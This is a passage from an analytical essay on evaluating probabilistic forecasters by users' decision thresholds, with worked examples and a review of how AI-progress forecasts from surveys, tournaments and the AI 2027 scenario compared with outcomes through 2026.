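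Threshold loss, relative economic value and net benefit always rank forecasters in the same order at any one threshold, so the choice between them depends mostly on the audience. Relative value is good for deciding whether a forecaster is worth paying for. Net benefit suits people who think in terms of cases caught.

### How much a small sample can establish

The comparison of A and B is uncertain because it depends on five events, and the public's preference for B depends on the two that A missed. Ehm and colleagues show this kind of uncertainty by plotting the difference between two curves with a 95% confidence band, calculated separately at each threshold. If the hundred questions are independent, the bands for the difference between A and B are roughly as follows.

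| Party | Better forecaster | Lead in total loss | 95% band for the lead | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed public | B | 1.4 | −1.3 to 4.1 | 375 |
| Regulator | A | 1.0 | −1.7 to 3.7 | 730 |
| Developer | A | 0.5 | −2.4 to 3.4 | 3,300 |

All three bands include zero, so the record doesn't establish which forecaster is better for any of the parties. The last column gives the number of questions needed for each band to exclude zero if the same pattern continued. More questions would be needed if they are related, as questions about AI often are.

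The same problem arises with real forecasting records. Ehm and colleagues compared probabilities that the US economy was shrinking in the current quarter from a survey of professional forecasters and from a simple model based on interest rates. Across 186 quarters, the professionals had the lower loss at every threshold. The band around the difference in loss excluded zero only at low thresholds, so the evidence was good enough for users who most feared missing a recession but inconclusive for the rest.

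A party should also not search the curve for a threshold at which the band excludes zero. With enough thresholds to choose from, the band may exclude zero at one of them by chance. This is another reason for parties to state their thresholds before seeing the results.

### Rankings that changed with the decision

In *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, Raeth and Ludwig tested how much this matters for real weather forecasts. They compared forecasts from IFS ENS, the physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, with those from ArchesWeatherGen, a machine-learning model. The forecasts covered Europe in 2021, up to 15 days ahead. Raeth and Ludwig gave each forecast to a simulated user who chose the action with the lowest expected cost, then calculated what that action would have cost.

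The first task was protecting crops from frost. The two models scored about equally on the CRPS for temperature forecasts 15 days ahead. Users of ArchesWeatherGen paid up to 15% less than users of IFS ENS for hardy crops, which die only in severe cold, but up to 11% more for crops that suffer in mild cold. The two groups of farmers face the same kind of decision and differ only in the temperature that harms their crops.

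The second task was protecting people from heat. The models again differed little on standard measures, but with forecasts ten days ahead, ArchesWeatherGen's users paid up to 9% less when the danger temperature was set high. ArchesWeatherGen also did better around the Mediterranean than in central Europe, which an average over the whole continent can hide.

In the third task, a wind farm had to promise how much power it would deliver and pay a penalty for any shortfall, and the models' costs were close. Raeth and Ludwig suspect this is because the decision depends on the whole range of wind speeds, as the CRPS does, whereas a farmer needs accuracy only near one temperature.

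The percentages are the largest differences across many versions of each task, so typical differences were smaller. Raeth and Ludwig also checked each model against a different record of the actual weather, which could explain part of the differences. Still, we would expect the reversal between hardy and delicate crops if each model is more accurate in a different part of the temperature range.

They also measured how accurately users could predict their losses from the forecasts. In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) call a forecast decision-calibrated if the loss a user expects after choosing the best action matches the loss the user then incurs. For frost, the gap between expected and actual loss was up to 19% smaller with ArchesWeatherGen in some versions of the task and up to 15% larger in others. A party that has to budget for false alarms and missed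 events would care about this gap as well as the average loss.

Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, found a similar reversal with a different kind of decision. They took ten models' forecasts of Covid-19 hospital admissions in each US state for 3 January 2022 and imagined using each model to divide 15,000 units of medical supplies among the states. A model's score was the number of patients who would have gone without because supplies went to the wrong states. The model that ranked second on a standard measure of accuracy ranked eighth on this score, and the model that allocated supplies best ranked fourth for accuracy. The best allocator's forecasts were too low overall, but they were more accurate about which states needed more than others, which is what matters when dividing a fixed stock.

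Over 13 weeks the two rankings were much more alike, so one week's reversal should not count for too much. Simply dividing the supplies by population did better than any individual model, which an evaluator who compared the models only with one another would not have noticed. Only a combination of many models beat allocation by population.

Limited resources can also reverse the choice between A and B. Suppose the exposed public's agency has enough staff to prepare for only ten of the hundred dangers. With A, it would choose the ten dangers that A puts at 30%, three of which occur. B gives it no way to choose among the forty dangers at 12%, and ten picked at random would include 1.25 events on average. The agency should now follow A, even though the agency's threshold is still 2%. Evaluators therefore need to ask how many dangers a party can prepare for, as well as what its threshold is.

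### When one forecast can serve everyone

A party that relies only on a calibrated forecaster can act as if the forecast probabilities were correct, whatever its threshold. Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that this holds even if better forecasts are possible. The party's losses will also match, on average, the losses it expected from the forecasts.

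A forecaster can be calibrated without being informative, just by always giving the base rate. Two calibrated forecasters can also rank differently for different users. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters who answer the same ten questions. The first gives 20% to five of them and 80% to the other five. The second gives 50% to six, 0% to two and 100% to two. The second has the better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.16, but another bounded proper scoring rule reverses the order. A user with a threshold of 10% would lose 0.5 with the first and 0.3 with the second, while a user with a threshold of 50% would lose 1.0 with the first and 1.5 with the second.

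A forecaster may not know how users weigh errors. In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) prove that good calibration can still guarantee forecasts that serve all users well, but optimising for a single rule such as the Brier score cannot. Their measure, the U-calibration error, is the most that any user could lose by following the forecaster instead of always assuming the event's usual frequency. It covers all bounded proper scoring rules, but for yes-or-no questions an evaluator can estimate it to within a factor of two by finding the largest loss at any single threshold.

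For A the worst threshold is 1%, where following A gives a total loss 1.1 higher over the hundred questions than assuming 5% every time. Following B is no worse than that assumption at any threshold, so B's U-calibration error is zero. Yet B is slightly miscalibrated, because none of the events it put at 1% happened and 12.5% of those it put at 12% did. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that calibration is sufficient but not necessary to protect every user. The protection is modest, because it only means that B will not leave anyone worse off than having no forecaster, and the developer does no better with B than without it.

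*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) compares a forecaster with a corrected version of itself. Suppose events forecast at 40% happen 20% of the time, and events forecast at 60% happen 80% of the time. Someone with a threshold of 50% loses nothing from these errors, because the corrected forecasts would lead to the same actions. Someone with a threshold of 30% would wrongly act on the 40% forecasts. The paper's measure, calibration decision loss, is the most that any user could gain from the correction in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1.

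Hu and Wu show that the gain from correcting a forecaster's probabilities is at most twice the average gap between those probabilities and the actual frequencies. That gap is 0.011 for A and 0.008 for B, so no such user could have gained more than 0.022 per question from correcting A's probabilities, or 2.2 over the hundred questions. This limit is not very reassuring to a cautious party, since the public's whole loss with A was 2.1.

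Some methods also generate forecasts with a guaranteed limit on this loss, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. The limit for Hu and Wu's method shrinks roughly in proportion to $\ln T/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of forecasts. For 100 forecasts that is 0.46, ignoring constants, on a scale where the largest possible loss is 1. Such guarantees are useful for systems that make thousands of forecasts and receive quick feedback, but of little use for a few dozen questions about dangerous capabilities.

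### Combining forecasters

An evaluator can also try to build a forecast that is at least as good as both A and B for everyone, instead of choosing between them. Foster and Hart study a version of this called calibeating. A new forecaster calibeats A if its Brier score is at least as good as A's would have been if each of A's probabilities had been corrected to the actual frequency. They show that this guarantee can fail under other scoring rules, so a forecaster who calibeats A may still be worse than A for some users. The problem does not arise if the new forecaster meets a stronger condition, which is to be calibrated within every combination of its own forecast and A's. Nobody can then gain by also consulting A.

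The idea is easy to apply to A and B in hindsight, by grouping the questions according to what both of them said:

| A's forecast | B's forecast | Questions | Events | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 60 | 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 12% | 30 | 2 | 6.7% |
| 30% | 12% | 10 | 3 | 30% |

If a combined forecaster had given these frequencies as probabilities, the losses would have been 0.7 for the public, 2.5 for the regulator and 3.25 for the developer. These are the losses each party would have had with its preferred forecaster, so the combination dominates both A and B. The parties disagreed about whom to follow only because they wanted to treat the middle group differently, and the combined forecast lets them do so.

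This is harder to do before the outcomes are known. Two events in thirty questions are compatible with a true frequency from about 1% to 22%, so the regulator could not be confident that the middle group would belong below its threshold on the next hundred questions. The evaluator should calculate the frequencies from one set of questions and test the combination on another.

### When recalibration helps

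Recalibration replaces a forecaster's stated probabilities with the frequencies seen in the past. Events that A gave a 1% chance happened 2.2% of the time. If the public had known that in advance, it would have acted on all of A's questions and lost 1.9 instead of 2.1.

That gain carries over to new questions only if A's bias persists, and A may not have been biased. If events given 1% happen 1% of the time, there is still a 23% chance that at least two of ninety will happen. If A was right and merely unlucky, a public that trusted the correction would act on each of the next ninety such questions and expect to lose about 1.8, compared with 0.9 if it had taken A's forecasts at face value.

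Biases can also vary with the subject. In the AI Digest's survey for 2025, the median forecast was too low for Cybench and too high for SWE-bench Verified, so using the error on one benchmark to correct the forecast for the other would have made that forecast worse. Gopalan and Hu describe a stricter standard, multicalibration, which requires forecasts to be calibrated within many subgroups as well as overall. For AI, the subgroups might be biological and cyber risks, or questions about one developer. Dividing the questions into more subgroups leaves fewer in each for estimating how often the forecast events happen.

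Even perfect recalibration can't add information about which of the forty questions are the dangerous ones. It would only change B's forecast from 12% to 12.5%, so the developer would still never have a reason to act.

### Reaching one verdict

Sometimes the parties need to choose a single forecaster, perhaps because a government can fund only one forecasting team. If neither forecaster dominates and there is no reliable way to combine them, the choice depends on how much weight to give the harm that errors would cause each party.

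Publishing the whole Murphy diagram leaves that question to the reader. This works well when each party knows its own threshold and makes its own decision, but it doesn't help the official who has to sign the contract.

The official could instead behave as a social planner, who adds up everyone's losses. Elliott and colleagues describe choosing a scoring rule in these terms. In their storm example, a forecaster might weight fishermen and restaurant owners by their share of the population or by the revenue they bring in. With A and B, the result depends on how the planner compares one party's losses with another's:

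| What the planner assumes is equal for all three parties | Total loss with A | Total loss with B |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of the two error costs | 7.85 | 7.95 |
| The cost of a missed event | 9.25 | 9.60 |
| The cost of a false alarm | 143 | 85 |

The totals use different units, so only the two figures in a row are comparable. Threshold losses use the first row's scale, on which A wins narrowly. B would win on that scale if the public had more than about 35% of the weight instead of a third. If a false alarm does each party the same amount of harm, a missed event harms the public far more than the others, and B wins easily. The planner cannot determine from any forecasting record which assumption is right. That requires evidence about how much each party has at stake, and a judgement about how to compare a developer's lost revenue with a citizen's risk of harm.

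Another approach is to minimise the largest regret, where a party's regret is its extra loss from not having the forecaster that suits it better. Choosing A leaves the public with a regret of 1.4, while choosing B leaves the regulator with 1.0 and the developer with 0.5. The largest regret is smaller with B, so this method favours B, as it does under all three assumptions in the table. The method protects whoever would suffer most from the choice, however few they are, but it is easy to manipulate by changing who is included. If the public were left out, for example, the method would favour A, because A would leave no one with any regret.

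Finally, the evaluator can keep separate scorecards and let the public follow B while the regulator and developer follow A. This suits private decisions, such as how a household prepares for an attack on the power grid. It works less well when one party's decision binds the others, because the developer's scorecard may leave out the harm its missed events cause the public. A regulator acting on the public's behalf should follow B if the public's 2% threshold is the right one for the decision.

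### What to publish

A report on A and B that gave only their scores would be nearly useless to all three parties. For others to be able to use or challenge the comparison, it should contain:

- every question, outcome and stated probability, so that a party with a different threshold can do its own calculation
- each party's error costs, any limit on how often it can act, and the date on which it stated them
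- the number of false alarms and missed events each party would have had with each forecaster, alongside the figures for always acting and never acting
- the Murphy diagram, with a confidence band for the difference between forecasters
- how often events happened at each stated probability, and for any recalibrated or combined forecast, which earlier questions supplied the frequencies
- if there is a single verdict, the weights or rule behind it and whether another reasonable choice would reverse it.

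## What the track record of AI forecasts shows

Since 2022, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests of its abilities and how much AI companies would earn. Most were right that AI would have little effect on jobs and economic growth by now, and some expected more public concern than there was. The underestimates are a reason to raise some forecasts of AI capability. But the evidence comes from a few related outcomes in one period of fast progress, which is too little to determine how much to raise them.

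### Test scores and mathematics

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts, who answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group put on four AI outcomes that occurred:

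| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The gap between the groups matters most to users with low thresholds. Suppose a user could have prepared for each of the four outcomes. With a threshold of 10%, the user would have prepared for only one if they followed the superforecasters, and for three if they followed the experts. With a threshold of 50%, they would have prepared for none, whichever group they followed.

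The experts' higher figures don't prove that they understood AI better, because experts may expect more change in their own fields. That tendency would improve their forecasts when progress is fast and worsen them when it is slow. In climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, against $4.50 for the superforecasters and an actual cost of $7.50.

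Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Individuals in both groups did much better than a sample of the educated public, but they did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The median of the participants' forecasts was far more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the extended trend. A user who saw only these overall results would not know how much the two groups differed on AI.

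Forecasters had already underestimated language models' scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge in contests that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned in 2021. In 2019, Open Philanthropy had commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clearly resolved by June 2023 and found that progress on benchmarks had again beaten the forecasts.

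AI forecasts have not always underestimated progress. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, written after the release of ChatGPT, concluded that the predictions as a whole had been about right. An evaluator who had studied only that survey would have seen no reason to correct later forecasts.

The AI Digest's survey for 2025 also did fairly well on test scores. Besides a central forecast, some respondents gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. The results, as Epoch AI reported them, were:

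| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of 80% ranges containing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems, where 1 is the human experts' level) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% (at first 66.3%) | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
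| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
| Americans who call computers or technological advances the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

Overall, about 77% of the ranges contained the outcome, so they look well calibrated. But everyone was predicting the same outcomes, and there were only seven, so the result could have been much worse if one or two had turned out differently.

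These respondents may have done better than the 2022 tournament's participants because they were forecasting only a year ahead. They were also a different kind of group, as most came through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

Results from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) suggest that it mattered who was asked to forecast. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included economists and think-tank researchers as well as computer scientists. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI progress, joined the panel in August 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he recalls forecasting a top score of 32% on FrontierMath by the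 end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists' forecasts. The AI Digest's respondents had already predicted 40% for the end of 2025, and they were right. By September 2026 the top score was 94%.

LEAP's forecasts for other tests were also too low. At the end of 2025, the median expert expected a top score of 14% in 2026 on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the score the median expert had forecast for 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had between them already solved three of those five, so only two were new. The forecast was still too low, but the jump in ability was smaller than the scores suggest.

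In spring 2026 the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes four times out of five, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best model's horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd had forecast about six hours for the end of 2026, and in October he still thought that was about right.

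The largest errors concerned research mathematics. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. That forecast is not wrong as stated, but if the chance were the same every year, it would imply only about 6% in the first year, and many experts probably thought the chance would start lower and rise. Todd had put the probability at 7% by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive,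 was one of the few who predicted such rapid progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

### Dangerous capabilities

The AI Digest's questions about OpenAI's risk tiers are closer to the decisions regulators face. Three of the four resolved, and all three ratings rose. The table shows what would have happened to parties that followed the median forecasts at three decision thresholds.

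| Threshold | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (30%) | Cybersecurity (60%) | Model autonomy (65%) | Total threshold loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Prepared | Prepared | Prepared | 0 |
| 50% | Missed event | Prepared | Prepared | 0.5 |
| 70% | Missed event | Missed event | Missed event | 0.9 |

The same forecasts look perfect to the first party and useless to the third. But none of these parties could have had a false alarm, because the rating changed on every question. As in the forecaster's dilemma, someone who always answered 100% would look perfect at every threshold.

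To learn about false alarms, an evaluator needs questions that resolve "no". Suppose the AI Digest had asked about seven more ratings, respondents had again given between 30% and 65%, and none had risen. The party with a threshold of 10% would have had seven false alarms, for a total loss of 0.7. The party with a threshold of 70% would have had none but would still have lost 0.9. The first party would also know that the forecasts had not helped it choose when to prepare, since it would have prepared all ten times.

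Some respondents may have given low probabilities because they misjudged the companies' incentives. Many explained their Cybench forecasts by saying that developers would be reluctant to publish high cybersecurity scores because they would attract scrutiny. Epoch AI thinks a similar belief may have slightly lowered the forecasts for biological risk. If so, an evaluator who corrected those forecasts only for underestimating the models would be correcting partly for the wrong mistake.

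The Forecasting Research Institute's July 2025 biosecurity study avoids that problem because one of its questions was about a test result rather than a company's announcement. OpenAI's o3 matched a top team of virologists on the test at least five years earlier than most participants had expected, even though most were specialists in biology or biosecurity.

Participants had also estimated how much that result would raise the risk, so a user can see how the mistake would affect a decision. An agency with a 1% threshold for acting would have waited if it relied on the median expert's basic estimate of epidemic risk, which was 0.3%. But the median estimate was 1.5% if AI passed the test, so by the experts' reasoning the agency should have acted as soon as o3's result was known. Conditional forecasts can thus be useful even when forecasters get the timing of the condition badly wrong.

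The study does not show that the experts underestimated the chance of an epidemic. That question is about 2028, and a year without such an epidemic would be nearly as likely at a risk of 1.5% as at 0.3%. An attacker would also need to do more than match virologists on a test.

LEAP's ninth wave, from May and June 2026, included more direct questions about harm. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. These forecasts are too recent to add to anyone's track record. The panel also forecast that losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025, would reach $25 billion in 2026 if AI progressed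 slowly and $31 billion if it progressed rapidly. That question should be easier to grade than most questions about harm, although the two scenarios concern progress up to 2030.

### Revenue, jobs and public opinion

Forecasters' accuracy on benchmark scores is a poor guide to how well they can predict AI's effects on society. The AI Digest's respondents made a much larger error on revenue than on most test scores. After only a year, the three companies' annualised revenue was almost double the median forecast.

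Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew by a factor of about 4.8. Even tripling from the correct starting point would have brought it to only $19.2 billion.

LEAP's superforecasters also underestimated revenue for 2026, expecting OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of the year. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast for leading AI companies' revenue, $225 billion, may turn out too high.

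Forecasts of the wider economy did better. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026, and there were none. This was a success for people deciding whether to leave a job or retrain, although the simplest formula would also have predicted no large change. Forecasters slightly underestimated how quickly AI would spread at work. Most thought people would use AI in 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

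The AI Digest's respondents overestimated public concern. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or technological advances as the country's most important problem, but the result was about 0.6%. Some respondents with the highest forecasts expected job losses and worries about AI safety to attract far more attention. A politician who relied on these forecasts to prepare for a surge of public anger in 2025 would have acted on a false alarm.

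Government action is hard to forecast partly because small details decide whether an event counts. LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and the experts gave a 25% chance of this by 2028. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had already released both models, so the suspension did not count and the question stayed open. A company that had assumed there would be no such intervention before 2028 would have been unprepared, even though the forecast was not yet wrong.

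The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, has a longer record that does include predicted events that did not happen. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them. The State of AI Report (2026) counts 69 graded predictions since 2018, of which 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 did not. Its predictions about the industry were right more often than those about geopolitics or investment, though only four predictions on each of the last two topics were graded. One failed prediction from 2025 was that a major retailer would make more than 5% of its online sales through AI agents within a year.

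Many of the failed predictions came true after their deadlines. In 2023 the report predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. Nobody did so by the deadline, but someone did later. How much such an error matters depends on who uses the forecast. A regulator that used the extra year to train inspectors would lose little, while a chip supplier that borrowed money to build a factory could lose a great deal.

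These predictions have no probabilities attached, so nobody can check their calibration, but a user can still check how often the predicted events happened. Leaving out the partial successes, 59% did, which would justify acting on the predictions for anyone with a threshold below 59%. Counting the partial successes as failures lowers the figure to 48%, and a party with a threshold of 50% should then wait. The report's own staff decide which predictions count as partial successes, so such a party has reason to read those 13 verdicts itself. The list includes only events that someone expected, so it can't show how many important events the forecasters missed, which is the opposite of the gap in the three risk-tier questions.

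### Forecasters who expected fast progress

People who expected faster progress than most others did have often forecast well since 2025. Todd finds that those who were too optimistic were mostly company leaders, and only slightly so. He estimates that what they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to eighteen. That error is small for someone arguing about whether AI will transform society this century, but a delay of another year is a costly false alarm for a firm that plans its staffing around the six-month date.

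The statistician Nate Silver expected AI to match top human forecasters in 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it in one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025). The Institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably reached parity on the Institute's benchmark, according to Telling the Future. Cowen's forecast therefore looks much better than Silver's, but the question is not quite settled, because Wilson found that professionals still took the top four individual places in a tournament that summer.

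*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the most detailed of the fast forecasts. In the scenario, AI automates programming and then AI research, and becomes far more capable than humans during 2027. The scenario includes many numerical predictions with dates, so the group can compare the actual pace of events with the pace in the story.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), the first measurement of the AI 2027 scenario's accuracy, estimated in February that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%, but OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The 65% is an average over categories of prediction. The average over individual predictions is 75%, and the median is 84%. The group preferred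 the lower figure because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, which it considered less informative about AI's abilities.

By August the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Some of the rise may be because the update left out older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which the scenario had put too high. The scenario's largest remaining error was overestimating how concerned the public would become about AI. It also had China merging its AI projects and making computing power a national priority by mid-2026, which had not happened.

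The comparison changed again in November, when METR estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was about twice as fast as its historical rate and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given such a large contribution less than a 4% chance. However, METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one.

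Even forecasters known for expecting fast progress have sometimes underestimated it, but they have not always erred in that direction. During 2025 the group moved its expected dates later. In April 2026 Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved them earlier again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding at AI companies went from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Expecting fast progress did not by itself make people better forecasters. In the AI Digest's survey, people who expected machines to outperform human workers at everything by 2030 were about as accurate on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three project members who shared their names came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They did well on Cybench, where progress was faster than most people expected, and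 on public concern, which grew more slowly than most expected. They did worst on questions where they had predicted too much progress.

### How far to correct future forecasts

How strongly the track record supports raising everyone's forecasts of AI capability depends on how many independent mistakes it contains. If the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament had been independent, the chance of all four occurring would have been about 1 in 500 by the experts' probabilities and 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. Either would be strong evidence of bias.

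But the outcomes were not independent, because better language models raised all the scores. At the other extreme, suppose that AI would reach the other three scores whenever it won olympiad gold. The chance of all four would then equal the chance of olympiad gold alone, which the experts put at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%. The real dependence is somewhere between these extremes. The evidence that superforecasters were biased is still fairly strong, while the experts may have been partly unlucky.

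An evaluator also can't determine from the four outcomes how large a correction to make. All four happened, so raising every probability to 100% would have improved the scores most. Nobody would propose that for the next set of questions, but choosing a smaller correction requires judging how typical the last few years were.

Another difficulty is that forecasts of slow progress often fail first. A forecast of the best score by the end of 2026 can be proved too low in September, but it can't be proved too high until the year is over. When Todd published his review in October, several of the 2026 forecasts he discussed could only have been proved too low. Date questions have the same problem. The olympiad question resolved in 2025 only because AI had won gold by then. Otherwise it would still be open, along with most of the tournament's other questions. The tournament's next large group of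 questions resolves in 2030 and will provide a fairer test.

People are also more likely to publish a retrospective when they have a striking result to report. Todd chose which forecasters and questions to discuss, although he included his own failures, and the AI Futures Project chose which parts of its scenario still counted. The questions in the 2022 tournament and the AI Digest's survey were fixed in advance, so those results deserve more weight. The survey's benchmark forecasts also came closest to the outcomes.

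Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, and many of his forecasts were too low for the same reason. A forecaster who has since adopted the faster trend has already corrected that mistake, and raising the forecast further would mean predicting another acceleration. The past errors don't support that prediction, though METR's estimate for Anthropic is some evidence that another acceleration has begun.

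Forecasters have been changing their minds. LEAP's panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026. The average rose by 0.39 among superforecasters and 0.20 among experts who answered both times. AI researchers' median date for human-level AI also moved, from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in one from 2023. Sarma and colleagues say it is unclear how much of that change reflects evidence, and note that researchers have long tended to place such AI 15 to 25 years ahead.

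People can also overreact to new evidence. OpenAI's o3 raised the top score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 24% within a month or so of the benchmark's release. In the AI Digest's survey, the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among respondents who answered before o3, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. After METR's November report, Mowshowitz thought that many people were making changes they should have made months earlier, and that some were going too far. But LEAP's time-horizon forecasts in spring 2026 were still too low, even though the panel had already seen faster progress.

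A forecasting platform's good overall record doesn't guarantee that its forecasts of dangerous AI are sound. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four platforms. The forecasts generally matched the observed frequencies, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

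An evaluator can check each forecast for mistakes found in past forecasts, rather than multiply every forecast by the same factor. One such mistake is adding percentage points to a test score when progress is closer to proportional. Todd realised that, on a difficult test, going from 10% to 20% is about as large a step as going from 2% to 4%. Someone who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and then expects a model at 10% to reach only 12% has probably forecast too little progress. Another mistake is relying on an outdated starting figure, as the revenue forecasters did. These checks can also lower a forecast, for example when a benchmark has so many faulty problems that its top score can't rise much further.

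### What the record means at low and high thresholds

A party that mainly fears missed events should take the past underestimates seriously even though their cause is uncertain. Suppose superforecasters give a dangerous capability a 7% chance of appearing within a year. A regulator thinks it equally likely that this forecast is right and that superforecasters are still underestimating AI, in which case the true chance would be about 20%. Its own estimate should be the average, 13.5%. If it prepares for such capabilities when their chance exceeds 10%, it should prepare for this one, although it would have waited if it had simply accepted the 7% forecast.

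The same correction makes no difference to a company with a threshold of 50%, because it would matter only if the original forecast were already close to 50%. The record is of little help for forecasts in that range. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters most clearly underestimated outcomes to which they had given low probabilities. On the AI Digest's questions about risk tiers, the two forecasts above 50% were on the right side of the company's threshold.

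A cautious party also gains from asking several groups. In the 2022 tournament, a party that used whichever group's probability was higher would have followed the experts on all four AI outcomes. It would have been ready for three of them at a threshold of 10% and for all four at 5%. It would also have more false alarms over the years, though we can't estimate how many from the published results on those four outcomes. Users who fear missed events may accept the extra false alarms, but they should record the dangers they prepare for that never appear, so that the next evaluation can count them.

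The capability forecasts are less useful to parties that fear false alarms, because so few of the best-known questions concern expected dangers that failed to appear. Predictions about society, some of which overestimated how much would change and how soon, are better evidence for them. A business deciding whether to replace its customer-service staff can't safely infer from AI beating the forecasts in mathematics that it will also beat forecasts of what customers accept or what regulators allow. The main exception is AI companies' revenue, which is evidence that businesses are buying AI faster than forecasters expected, but not that jobs will disappear at the same speed.

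A member of the public may want the government to prepare for an AI-assisted attack at a probability of 2%, but want strong evidence before giving up a career. For the first decision, the track record is a reason to think that dangerous capabilities may arrive before the median forecast date. For the second, it is a reason to watch employment in the relevant occupation rather than the latest benchmark scores.

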